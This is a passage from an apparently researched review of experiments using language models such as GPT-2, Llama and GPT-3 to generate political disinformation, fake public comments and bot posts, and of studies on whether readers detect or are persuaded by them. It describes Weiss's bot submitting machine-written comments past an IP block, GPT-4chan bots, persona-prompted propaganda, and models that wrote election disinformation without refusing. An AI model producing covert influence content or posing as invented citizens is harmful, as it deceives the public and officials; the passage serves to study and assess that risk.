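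Both the scoring program and the models may have learned mainly who each side tends to write about. Gupta and colleagues divided each word's frequency in articles from one side by its frequency in articles from the other. The most lopsided terms were names, such as Breitbart and Ivanka Trump, while "suspicion" was equally common on both sides.

Unlike FireEye, Gupta and colleagues also tested whether readers could tell GPT-2's text from human writing. Eighty people, 32 of them native English speakers, each saw ten pairs of excerpts and had to pick the one in each pair that a human had written. They picked the GPT-2 excerpt 49 per cent of the time, and the native speakers 46 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. But the excerpts were only three or four sentences long, and in the two GPT-2 examples that Gupta and colleagues published, the opening sentences repeat most of the real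 story word for word. If the readers saw excerpts like these, they were often comparing human writing with slightly altered human writing.

After light training in media bias, twenty-four of the readers judged the slant of the machine-written excerpts. They saw a slant 92 per cent of the time, but their judgement of its direction matched the program's only 63 per cent of the time. The match rose to about 68 per cent when cases in which they couldn't say were excluded, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their abstract that readers could easily identify the slant.

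Length may explain some of the disagreement. The researchers scored articles on the headline alone, the first three sentences, the first ten, and the whole text, and the ratings became more extreme at each step. Readers who saw three or four sentences therefore missed part of the slant. Tweets are even shorter, but the political side is usually much more obvious in a campaigner's tweet than in a news story.

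### A thousand comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

Max Weiss, a 21-year-old undergraduate at Harvard, went further than these researchers by sending his model's output to the US government. American agencies have to invite public comments on proposed rules and consider the relevant ones. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), Weiss had been studying how advocacy groups try to influence policy, and had seen how much effort goes into collecting good public comments. He realised that a bot could fake them.

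People had already mass-produced political comments by cruder means. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, cites an estimate that only 800,000 of them were likely unique and authentic. Most of the rest came from templates with interchangeable phrases. A sentence with eight slots and three options for each has 3⁸ = 6,561 versions, which is plenty for a campaign, but they all share the same structure, and that was how analysts later found them. Weiss wanted to know whether a language model could write comments without this shared structure.

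Weiss targeted Idaho's proposal to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Similar proposals in 17 other states had attracted 18,896 comments. He removed duplicates and the stock phrases of advocacy groups, changed the names of states, cities and governors to Idaho's, and fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on what remained. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them, kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant, and had a bot submit them over four days in late October 2019.

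The website accepted them all. After 897 comments it seems to have blocked the address of Weiss's laptop, but the bot sent the rest from other addresses. By the end of the comment period, machine-written comments made up 55.3 per cent of all 1,810 comments.

Many of the comments were written in the voices of invented people. One said she had been a social worker for over 35 years, and another worried about paying for a diabetic's medicine. The comments misled readers about who was speaking more than about the facts, since real opponents had made many of the same arguments against the plan, some of them successfully in court. Most of the comments opposed work requirements and some supported them, as in the real comments the model had learned from. Weiss could have submitted only one side, but he didn't test whether a one-sided batch would look equally natural.

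Weiss tested whether people could spot the fakes by recruiting respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 198 who finished, he counted only the answers of the 108 who had passed a screening test. Each saw 20 comments from a pool of 50 machine-written comments and 50 others of similar length. They were right 49.63 per cent of the time, almost exactly what guessing would achieve.

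| Source of the comment | Respondents answered "human" | Respondents answered "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss's model | 69 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Other members of the public | 67 per cent | 33 per cent |

Respondents tended to judge comments human, whether a person or a machine had written them. Everyone who saw one machine-written comment, written as if by a doctor worried about Idaho's poor, judged it human. Many of the comments from the public looked mechanical. Some were in capitals, some misnamed the programme "Medicare", and a few still contained the placeholder "[Insert Comment Here]", presumably left over from a form letter.

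So public comments are unusually easy to fake. Real people often write them from templates, which makes them stiff and repetitive, and nobody expects a personality. Weiss also discarded half of the output he read, so respondents saw only GPT-2 text that a human had selected. His screening test may also have made their task harder. To pass it, they had to recognise three comments he had picked for being irrelevant or incoherent, which could have taught them that machine writing is always nonsense. Still, the website accepted both a volunteer's form letter and comments a student had generated with a free model, and an official reading them couldn't have told which was which.

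Weiss withdrew his comments on the first working day after the comment period closed and gave the agency a list of them. His experiment tested whether generated comments could be submitted and pass as human, but it could not affect the decision. Tully and Foster later cited fabricated submissions to federal comment websites as an effective misuse of generative models, almost certainly referring to Weiss. But he had identified himself and removed the comments before they could mislead anyone about public opinion.

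Even if Weiss had left the comments in, it isn't clear that they would have mattered. Agencies have to respond to significant points rather than count comments as votes, and a point made in a thousand comments isn't a thousand times more significant. When ChatGPT revived the worry, Febrizio (2023) argued that it was unlikely to create new problems for federal rulemaking, given agencies' existing safeguards and practices. Weiss makes a stronger point about workload. Officials have to read relevant comments, so a flood of plausible ones could waste a great deal of their time even if it changed no minds, and he estimated that a campaign like his would cost less than $100.

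### Bots in public

By the end of 2019 the technique was simple enough for coursework. In *Deep Faking Political Twitter*, a project for Stanford's machine-learning course CS229, Madeline Liao, Ryan Ressmeyer and Sam Masling applied GPT-2 to the same problem.

Other people fine-tuned GPT-2 for fun. Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcaster, took the same size of GPT-2 that FireEye had used and fine-tuned it on the tweets of 22 public figures, including Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton. He had the models finish sentences and rewrite one another's tweets, let people vote on the results, and made pictures of the winners. The project took about four hours of programming and two weeks of computing. He had hoped to use the models to find out what a given person would say about a given topic, but found that they captured style better than meaning. If that is right,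 such a model can sound like Sanders while getting his views wrong, which would be more of a problem in propaganda than in a joke.

Openly labelled imitations like these are hard to classify as parody or deception, because only the label separates the two. Fridman's Clinton and FireEye's Russian troll came from the same model by the same method, and nothing in the wording of a fake Clinton tweet marks it as a joke. People presumably voted for the tweets they found funniest or most true to life, and the most lifelike tweets are also the most likely to fool somebody who never saw the label. It still seems fair to call the project parody, because Fridman told his audience what they were looking at. Researchers later collected tweets from 23 imitation bots, of several designs, as test material for detectors.

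A few builders deliberately left the label off. In *NotRealNews.net*, Dantuluri describes running a network of fake news sites for seven months to test whether a small model could spread fake news cheaply. He fine-tuned GPT-2 on hundreds of thousands of news articles and generated stories with the smallest version. By his own count, the network reached 12 million impressions.

That is the largest audience figure in any of these demonstrations and one of the hardest to interpret. An impression usually means only that a link or page appeared on somebody's screen. Facebook's figure of 126 million Americans for the Internet Research Agency has the same weakness. Dantuluri doesn't report how many people read a story to the end or believed it. Some of the reach may also have come from the sites linking to one another, an old way to raise search rankings that works equally well with human writing.

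In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board. 4chan is an anonymous forum known for racism and abuse. Kilcher named the model GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted about 30,000 messages on the same board in a few days. Many AI researchers condemned the experiment because it exposed people to hateful text without their consent, and Hugging Face disabled downloads of the model.

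GPT-4chan is suggestive but messy evidence. Real users replied to the bots and argued with them, so the posts passed at least casually as part of the conversation. But 4chan posters have no names or histories, which means a bot does not need to maintain a character, and abuse is about the easiest style to imitate. The board shows a flag for each poster's country, and regulars became suspicious when they noticed that somebody in the Seychelles was posting at all hours. Kilcher had no comparison group and did not survey the users, so nobody knows how many the bots fooled or whether the board changed afterwards.

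### A Reddit imitator with 7 billion parameters

More recent experiments use models far more capable than GPT-2 that still run on one computer. Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 on comments and replies from 16 Reddit communities. They compared the original and fine-tuned models, each with and without a prompt that gave the discussion's title and the community's name.

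The study's headline result is that people rated the fine-tuned and prompted model above real Reddit users for "credibility", by 3.87 to 3.71 on a scale of 1 to 5. But the survey question was how human-like each reply seemed, so a reader could give a reply 5 without believing it. The study was also meant to measure persuasiveness, but the survey question was about how provocative the replies were. The original model, prompted but not fine-tuned, scored highest on that question at 4.03, so fine-tuning was not what made the replies provocative.

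The gap of 0.16 is also too small to mean much. Sixteen people rated replies to ten comments, which gives at most 160 ratings for each set-up. Pazzaglia and colleagues don't say how much the ratings varied. If they typically differed from the average by about one point, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 0.22. Chance could produce an even larger gap than that, because the 160 ratings concern only ten human replies and so aren't independent. One or two dull replies could have pulled the human average below the machine's. It is safer to conclude that the raters found the best machine replies about as human as the real ones, and even that is tentative with so few raters.

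It is also unclear whose politics the model learned. The researchers put all 16 communities in one training set, including Trump supporters, people who mock incels, flat-earthers and fans of Elon Musk. They used sentiment alignment to check whether replies matched the ideology of the discussion, and the fine-tuned model scored 78.9 per cent against the original's 65.4. But sentiment is a poor substitute for ideology, because an angry post about immigrants and an angry post about the people who deport them have the same sentiment.

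Pazzaglia and colleagues give inconsistent details of their experiment. They say in one place that they trained on a single graphics processor and went through the data three times, and in another that they used eight processors and went through it twice. They give the model's size as 43.54 billion parameters, although it is a 7-billion-parameter model. They also say they trained 39,976,960 parameters, or 1.13 per cent of the total, which would make the total about 3.54 billion. The first 4 in 43.54 is therefore probably a typo, and the gap between 3.54 billion and 7 billion may come from the compressed format in which they stored the model. These inconsistencies don't make the ratings wrong, but they would make the experiment hard to repeat, and it needs repeating because it had only 16 raters.

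### Eight personas and a machine for a judge

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) gave four small models personas instead of fine-tuning them. Each of the eight personas was a short description of a character's ideology, way of speaking, tone and attitude to the discussion. One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational. Three of the models had between 24 and 30 billion parameters, and the fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser.

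The personas joined 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In one condition the model replied to the original post. In the other it replied to the comment that had changed the original poster's mind, so it had to deal with an effective counter-argument. Each of the four models wrote as all eight personas in every discussion under both conditions, for a total of 11,520 replies.

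Olejnik used a language model, with no human raters, to judge the replies, because he wanted to show that somebody could run the whole process, including quality control, on their own hardware. The model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on style, tone and political stance, and he calls the average of the three persona fidelity. The typical score was between 4.1 and 4.3.

A second score measured how strongly a reply expressed the persona's ideology:

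ideology score = 0.6 × adherence + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker

Adherence measures how well a reply's content matches the ideology, and intensity measures how forcefully the reply expresses it. Both are scored from 1 to 5. The marker is 1 if the reply contains cues typical of the ideology, such as nationalist themes for the far right, and 0 otherwise. A reply with adherence 5, intensity 4 and a marker scores 3.0 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 4.3, and the highest possible score is 4.6. For the four far-left and far-right personas, Olejnik also counted a reply as extreme if it had high intensity and a marker.

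| Model | Ideology score: replying to a post | Ideology score: answering a counter-argument | Extreme replies: replying to a post | Extreme replies: answering a counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 3.47 | 3.95 | 49% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 3.75 | 4.05 | 64% | 85% |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 3.45 | 3.88 | 43% | 73% |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 3.39 | 3.92 | 42% | 69% |

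Every model became more ideological and more extreme when it had somebody to argue with. The two increases aren't independent, because both measures include intensity and the marker. The extreme replies all came from personas that Olejnik had told to be on the far left or far right, so the models were following their instructions more fully. Nothing here suggests that a moderate persona becomes extreme in an argument. The pattern is still relevant because arguing with strangers was a large part of what the Internet Research Agency's commenters did.

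The choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. Differences between the models explained at most about 5 per cent of the variation in fidelity and ideology scores. When answering counter-arguments, the aggressive and sarcastic far-right persona gave extreme replies 94 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 37 to 67 per cent for the empathetic and analytical far-right persona. Choosing carefully among these four models would therefore make little difference, as would a developer's withdrawal of one of them.

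Olejnik also suggests that the extremes are easier to automate than moderate opinion, because a clear ideology gives the model clearer instructions. His data support this less well. The average ideology score was highest for the ordinary left, at 4.11, and lowest for the ordinary right, at 3.38, with both extremes in between. The ordinary right had only one persona, which Olejnik had told to be both empathetic and sarcastic, so its low score may partly reflect the difficulty of combining the two.

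The judge deserves more suspicion than the personas. It was Qwen3, one of the four models tested, so it might have favoured its own writing. It doesn't seem to have done so, since it gave its own replies the lowest fidelity scores. Olejnik repeated the scoring with the randomness turned off and got almost identical numbers, which shows that the judge is consistent, but its scores could still be wrong. Language models are trained on much the same public text and probably reproduce the same stereotypes of how a far-left activist talks. If one model writes the stereotype and the judge scores replies against the same stereotype, the fidelity score will be high even if a real far-left activist would find the reply unconvincing.

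The same judge classified none of the 11,520 replies as a refusal, which may be the most useful finding for judging the practical risk. CTEC and FireEye had to collect extremist or Russian posts and train GPT-2 on them before it would write in the right voice, whereas Olejnik needed only a paragraph of description. The models' safety training did not prevent this, at least for short English replies on the subjects that come up on ChangeMyView.

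Olejnik concludes that small groups, and even individuals, can now fully automate the production of influence content. His results reasonably support this for writing and grading single replies of about 300 characters. But his list of what an automated operation needs also includes a memory for each persona's life story, a way of deciding when and where to post, and covert access to platforms. He tested none of these, and thinks the remaining obstacle is the effort of putting the parts together. That may be right, though the agency's staff spent much of their time on this kind of work. He also thinks the personas' consistency could help defenders recognise them.

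### Effects on readers

Only Gupta and colleagues, Weiss, Pazzaglia and colleagues, and the survey of extremism experts recorded how people judged the text. They asked whether a person wrote it, which way it leaned, or how credible or provocative it was. The two projects that reached the most people, Dantuluri's news sites and GPT-4chan, didn't survey their readers. None of these demonstrations measured readers' political opinions before and after reading.

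Ethics explains part of this. Weiss withdrew his comments to keep them from influencing a decision about poor people's health insurance, and Olejnik kept his experiment offline to avoid deceiving real users. Gupta and colleagues left the effect on real readers to future research. But researchers can test persuasion without releasing propaganda to the public. They can recruit volunteers, show the posts to a random half of them, ask everyone the same political questions, and explain at the end who wrote what.

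## Whether readers can tell, and whether they believe

A reader can doubt a post's humanness (whether a person wrote it) or its credibility (whether it is right), and can doubt one without doubting the other. A man who suspects that a bot wrote a post about his local hospital closing may still believe it because he drove past last week and saw that the building was dark. His daughter may be certain that her uncle typed a post about rigged voting machines and still not believe it.

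Astroturfing depends on readers thinking that people wrote the posts, because it is meant to look like genuine public support. Spreading a false claim depends instead on readers believing the claim, which they may do without wondering who wrote it.

### What guessing looks like

Researchers measure how human a text seems by asking readers whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the score expected from guessing depends on how they ask. In a test with pairs, like the one Gupta and colleagues ran, each pair contains one human text and one machine text, so guessing gives 50 per cent however readily readers assume a text is human.

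Most studies show one text at a time, so the results depend heavily on how readily readers trust that a text is human. Suppose a reader can't tell the difference but answers "human" seven times out of ten. She will be right about 70 per cent of the human texts and 30 per cent of the machine texts, or 50 per cent overall if there are equal numbers of each. Someone who looked only at the machine texts would conclude that they had fooled her 70 per cent of the time. The fair test is whether readers say "human" as often about machine texts as about human ones.

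A credibility score of 3 out of 4 means little unless similar readers have also rated a human-written text on the same subject. The question "how credible is this story?" has no correct answer, so there is no chance level to compare the score with.

### GPT-2's news stories

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) ran the fullest test of the credibility of GPT-2's text, with three experiments reported in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. OpenAI, where Brundage worked, gave them early access to the model.

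In their first experiment, Kreps and colleagues took the opening of a New York Times story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had GPT-2 models with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters continue it. They discarded the continuations with the most errors or the least coherence. Groups of 100 to 125 people each read one version and rated it on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not at all credible". Readers found the smallest model's stories much less credible than the original. The researchers report that stories from the two larger models were about as credible as the original, and in one case more so.

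The selection wasn't very strict. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, one of the selected stories from the smallest model put a congressman in charge of a committee that does not exist. Another described "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father.

In their abstract, Kreps and colleagues conclude that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text". But they never asked readers who wrote the story. Readers who rated a machine's story as credible as a journalist's may have suspected a machine, or may never have thought about it. Every machine story also began with real sentences from the Times, which must have made it more convincing. The study is therefore good evidence of how credible readers found the stories, but very indirect evidence of whether they could tell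 that a machine wrote them.

The third experiment used no human selection. Each model wrote 300 stories, and a short program removed advertising lines, newsletter sign-ups and unfinished endings. For each model, about 200 people each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Williams and colleagues report average credibility index scores of 6.65 for the smallest model, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.93 for the largest. They describe these as scores for the models' best outputs, although the questions that make up the index appear only in the experiment without selection.

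Those averages make the three sizes look almost equal, which is probably misleading. The appendix also compares the full spread of ratings. At one point on the scale, the share of readers giving that rating or lower differed by 61 percentage points between the smallest and middle models. The largest such gap between the two bigger models was only 5 points. A 61-point gap is hard to reconcile with averages just 0.07 apart, so the smallest model's 6.65 may be too high. In the first experiment, too, going from 355 million to 774 million parameters helped a lot, and doubling the size again added little.

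Kreps and colleagues never randomly assigned readers to selected or unselected stories, so their experiments don't measure how much human selection helps. The third experiment also had no human-written story for comparison, so it doesn't show that raw GPT-2 output matches a journalist's. This gap matters when estimating the cost of an operation, because selection is slow. Weiss rejected about half of the comments he read.

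### Partisan readers and a warning

The second experiment used a more divisive subject, a caravan of Central American migrants heading for the US border. Kreps and colleagues took one story each from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News, and had the largest GPT-2 continue each one from its first sentence. Two people ranked the model's attempts, and readers saw only the best one for each story. The best continuation of the Associated Press story, a report from Tijuana, still mentioned the president of Ukraine. Each story appeared in three versions: the original, the model's continuation, and the same continuation with a warning. The resulting nine versions were divided among 1,506 people.

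None of the versions was labeled with its outlet, yet Democrats found the Huffington Post original the most credible and Republicans preferred the Fox one. Readers evidently worked out each story's politics from its content and trusted their own side. If readers judge posts the same way, reliably taking one side is much of what a model needs to do to be believed by people on that side.

The warning lowered the credibility of the Huffington Post version of the machine-written story among both Democrats and Republicans. Kreps and colleagues found Republicans especially willing to accept that someone had tampered with it. The warning made no difference to Democrats who read the Fox version, which already had low credibility.

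The warning covered much more than AI authorship, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of labelling text as AI-generated. It said that the article "might contain false or misleading information", perhaps to make readers angry, and listed doctored images and false attributions before AI-generated content. Most people would find a story less credible after reading that. No human-written story carried the warning, so nobody knows whether it would have reduced the credibility of real journalism just as much. A cleaner test would put a plain "a machine wrote this" label on half of the machine stories and half of the human ones.

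### Election posts from 13 models

Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, measured directly whether readers took machine-written text for human writing, using the kind of text that an influence operation would post. They recruited 2,340 people in Britain for three experiments. In two, the text accused a member of parliament of misusing campaign funds, in a left-wing voice in one and a right-wing voice in the other. In the third, with Londoners, it falsely claimed that the date of local elections had changed. Each participant saw machine-written text from only one of the 13 models. For each type of text (news openings, account biographies, posts and replies), 15 machine-written items appeared among 15 human ones.

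GPT-2 came second from last. The version tested had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to follow instructions but not fine-tuned on political posts, so it was not GPT-2 at its most convincing. Williams and colleagues give exact averages for only the top two models and compare all the others with GPT-2 by odds ratios. Odds are the chance of a "human" answer divided by the chance of any other answer. Llama 3 scored 62 per cent, so its odds were 62 to 38, or 1.63. Those odds were 3.49 times GPT-2's, so GPT-2's were about 0.47, equivalent to a humanness score of about 32 per cent. The same arithmetic gives rough figures for the other models.

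| Model | Parameters | Odds of "human" relative to GPT-2 | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 3.49 | 62% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | undisclosed | 3.19 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 (older version) | undisclosed | 2.81 | about 57% |
| Phi-2 | 2 billion | 2.49 | about 54% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 2.47 | about 54% |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 2.30 | about 52% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 2.22 | about 51% |
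| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 2.17 | about 50% |
| Flan-T5 | 2.9 billion | 2.11 | about 50% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 1.58 | about 42% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 1.32 | about 38% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 1 | about 32% |
| T5 | 2.9 billion | 0.37 | about 15% |

The estimates could be off by a few points, because the odds ratios also adjust for factors such as the reader's age and politics, but the pattern is clear enough. Phi-2, which is barely larger than GPT-2 but was released nearly five years later, did at least as well as GPT-4, so readers could spot GPT-2 more because of its age than its size.

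Llama 2 did badly for a different reason. Some of its "posts" were refusals to write the post, which immediately revealed that a model had written them. Without these refusals, it would have been among the best.

Refusals were otherwise rare. Williams and colleagues sent each model 2,200 plain requests for election disinformation, without trying to get around its safety training. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini refused more than 10 per cent of any category. Mistral, which runs on an ordinary computer, refused none. The five earliest models, including GPT-2, produced 83.5 per cent of all incoherent or evasive answers.

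Participants took Llama 3's and Gemini's items for human more often than the items that people had written. This "above-human" result needs some care because another team of researchers wrote the human items, so the comparison is with academics imitating angry voters. Participants also probably expected about half of the items to be fake. Someone who gives out 15 "human" labels and gives nine of them to machine items has only six left for the items people wrote. This would make human scores fall as machine scores rise, and the two had a correlation of −0.92. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also think the result may be a sign that machine text will make people distrust real posts.

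Seeing 15 items from one model together probably made them easier to identify as machine-written. In two of the experiments, items that differed more from the model's other output were more likely to pass as human. An ordinary user who saw only one such post would not have that clue, though someone reading fifty replies from the same operation might.

Most models did best on posts and replies. They did worst on the London election date, which suggests that local detail is still hard to fake. Average humanness there was 44 per cent, compared with 53 and 48 per cent for the accusations against the politician.

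### True and false tweets

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, tested both credibility and authorship with the same tweets, whereas Kreps and colleagues tested only credibility and Williams and colleagues only authorship. They had GPT-3 write true and false tweets on eleven subjects, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth, and collected real tweets on the same subjects. Each of 697 people judged one tweet per subject.

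| Tweet | Judged it accurate | Judged that a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| True, by a person | 72% | 67% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 66% |
| False, by a person | 8% | 60% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 11% | 60% |

Respondents could not tell whether a person or a machine had written a tweet. Whoever the author was, they said "person" about two-thirds of the time for true tweets and 60 per cent of the time for false ones, so they took false tweets for a machine's work slightly more often.

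Belief followed a different pattern. GPT-3's false tweets deceived 3 more people in every hundred than human-written ones did. This difference, the basis for "disinforms" in the study's title, is statistically solid but small. GPT-3 had a larger advantage with true tweets, which readers believed more often than human-written ones by 12 percentage points. Spitale and colleagues attribute that advantage to clearer writing. It may matter more for astroturfing than the title suggests, because invented citizens can be used to sway opinion with true statements.

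These percentages may not apply to party politics. Most people already know that the Earth is round, and Spitale and colleagues used only tweets that two experts could agree were true or false. Readers who see a made-up figure for hospital closures in Ohio usually have nothing to check it against, so more than 11 per cent of them might well believe it.

People's confidence that they could recognise AI text also fell, from about 2.7 on a five-point scale before the test to 1.7 after it, when they had not yet seen their scores. Their confidence that they could spot disinformation rose.

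### Human detection in 2025 and 2026

Dawkins and colleagues ran the closest recent test of short political posts, a human study which confirmed that fine-tuning makes posts on contested topics harder to detect. Other new studies have better data on readers but use different material.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested whether readers could tell human-written posts from ones a model had rewritten. Readers correctly identified 67.3 per cent of the human posts but only 43.0 per cent of the altered ones. They answered "AI" for 43 per cent of altered posts and about 22 per cent of human ones, which suggests they had some ability to tell the two apart, though they usually leaned towards judging a post human. The researchers conclude that readers do not notice the alteration, but in that case readers would have answered "AI" equally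 often for both kinds of post.

In the same experiment, readers spotted 48.9 per cent of the posts that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large commercial model, had altered, but only 37.2 per cent of those from Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters. Yet they found Gemma 3's posts less trustworthy. Perhaps clumsy writing seemed more human to them but less reliable.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) draw the stronger conclusion in *Can Humans Tell?* that people can't distinguish machine text from human text. Their participants rated news fragments on two sliders, one running from machine to human and the other from fake to legitimate. The average machine-to-human rating for each of six models was close to the midpoint, including for models with 7 billion parameters. But a midpoint average doesn't show that participants were guessing, because they may still have rated human text higher. About 98 per cent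 of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgements were split in the same way, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human text, too few to rule out a modest difference.

The study's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports that 1,054 participants each rated at least five fragments, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, but the total it gives is less than half that. Its finding that accuracy falls after about 30 fragments is plausible, but most participants rated fewer than that.

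So readers in 2026 seem to do no better than guessing, or only slightly better, at least with short texts. Even a slight advantage would be of little use on a real platform. Suppose that 10 posts in every 1,000 are machine-written and that a reader performs as well as the LinkedIn participants. She would suspect about 4 of the 10 and wrongly suspect about 220 of the other 990, so fewer than one in fifty of her suspicions would be right.

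### Surveys and scrolling

People in these studies read posts more attentively than almost anyone reads a feed. Surveys often show posts one at a time, which forces people to pay attention to each one, whereas they scroll past many posts on a real feed. *Yourfeed* (2022) describes a mock social media site that researchers built partly to address this problem. In a pilot with 876 people, time per post fell as the session went on. Spitale and colleagues' respondents spent an average of 20 to 29 seconds on each tweet. When Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) used the mock site for *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement*, they excluded views longer than 30 seconds from their analysis.

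People read posts more carefully in a survey than in a feed, so they have a better chance of noticing a strange phrase or a false claim. Surveys therefore probably understate how many machine posts pass as human and how often people who read a false post believe it. However, they overstate how many people read such posts.

A common and correct reply is that surveys make people suspicious. Someone who has just agreed to sort humans from machines will look for machines, while someone checking the news won't. But suspicion doesn't offset the effect of careful reading, since both make machine posts look less human in a survey than they would in a feed. Suspicion also leads people to mistake human posts for machine ones, so surveys exaggerate how often readers doubt genuine posts. This is less of a problem for the credibility ratings in Kreps and colleagues' experiments, because nobody was asked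 to look for a machine, although asking whether a story is credible invites some doubt.

The missing context biases the results the other way. A real post comes with a profile, a posting history and a list of followers, and a reader may well distrust a week-old account that posts only about immigration. Spitale and colleagues showed their tweets under random names with no history, which would have made a careless operation's posts look more human than they would in practice. None of these studies showed the same posts both in a survey and on a live platform, so the size of each bias is unknown.

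Lin and colleagues had 628 participants scroll through 120 real posts, any of which they could like or share. Participants looked at sensational posts slightly longer but were more likely to like or share credible ones. However, the longer someone looked at a sensational post, the more likely they were to share it. The sharing was hypothetical, but if real users behave the same way, an operation that needs strangers to spread its posts, as the Internet Research Agency did, would usually gain more from believable posts than from outrageous ones.

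## Whether the posts change political opinions

People can believe that a person wrote a post and accept its claims without changing how they vote. Researchers measure persuasion by comparing people who read a text with similar people who did not. For example, they might randomly assign 1,000 people to read a post in favour of a fuel tax and another 1,000 (the control group) to read nothing, then ask everyone about the tax. If 44 per cent of the readers and 41 per cent of the control group support it, the post had an effect of 3 percentage points. The control group is needed because most readers who agree with a post already agreed before reading it.

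Persuasion in this sense includes both honest argument and deception. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and calls deceiving them manipulation. If a fake nurse's account posts a true figure about hospital closures, the post does some of both, and a survey records only how far readers' opinions moved.

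An operation may also seek effects that such a survey would miss. A woman who mildly supports the tax may become certain of her view but still give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Fifty fake accounts may mislead her about what most of her neighbours think. Or a flood of contradictory posts may tire her until she stops following politics. Researchers have tested persuasion far more often than any of these effects.

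### GPT-2 and the migrant caravan

Kreps, McCain and Brundage asked readers of their caravan stories what they thought about immigration and whether the stories were credible. According to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, none of the stories changed attitudes to immigration, even those that matched the reader's politics. Stories from the other side didn't make Republicans more supportive of restrictions.

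This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only about 500 people read the stories based on each outlet. On a yes-or-no question, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points. The texts were also news reports that mostly described the caravan rather than arguing about it, and many Americans had made up their minds about immigration long before. The experiment shows little more than that GPT-2 did not dramatically change opinions on a subject where they are hard to change.

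### GPT-3 against real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, set a more demanding standard by comparing GPT-3's articles with real propaganda. They took six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, a sentence or two containing the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles per topic.

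The researchers then surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person gave an opinion on four of the six claims without reading anything about them, and on the other two after reading an article about each. The answers given without reading served as the control.

| What people had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
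| GPT-3's articles, after a fluent English speaker improved the instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Improved instructions, best article of three on each topic | 52.7% |

The last row overstates how persuasive the model's articles are. "Best" means the article that won the most agreement in this survey, which a propagandist would not know in advance, and picking the highest of three uncertain scores favours articles that scored well by chance. The other rows support the conclusion that a person who spent a little time on instructions or selection could use the model to match the persuasiveness of real propaganda.

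A rise of about 20 points is very large for political persuasion, and the choice of claims probably explains much of it. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Hardly anyone has a settled view on that beforehand, so a single article supplies most of what the reader has heard about it. Someone can also accept the claim without changing their opinion of the wall. Goldstein and colleagues asked their questions in the same survey that presented the articles. They chose articles over tweets because models tended to get worse as texts got longer, which made the test harder for GPT-3 but also gave each text more room to persuade than a post would have.

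The result does hold for propaganda that a real outlet published. *Generative propaganda* presents a survey experiment on articles about the war in Ukraine from DC Weekly, a Russian-backed site. The experiment compared articles from before and after the site adopted AI tools. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that the newer articles were no less credible or persuasive.

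### What a bigger model adds

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested whether only the largest models can persuade. They used 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters, about half the size of the smallest GPT-2, up to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading commercial models of the time. They did not test GPT-2 itself. Each model wrote 30 messages of about 200 words arguing for positions such as abolishing the electoral college. Almost 26,000 Americans then read one message or none and rated their support for a position from 0 to 100.

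On average, a message moved people 5.77 points towards its position. Size helped, but by less and less:

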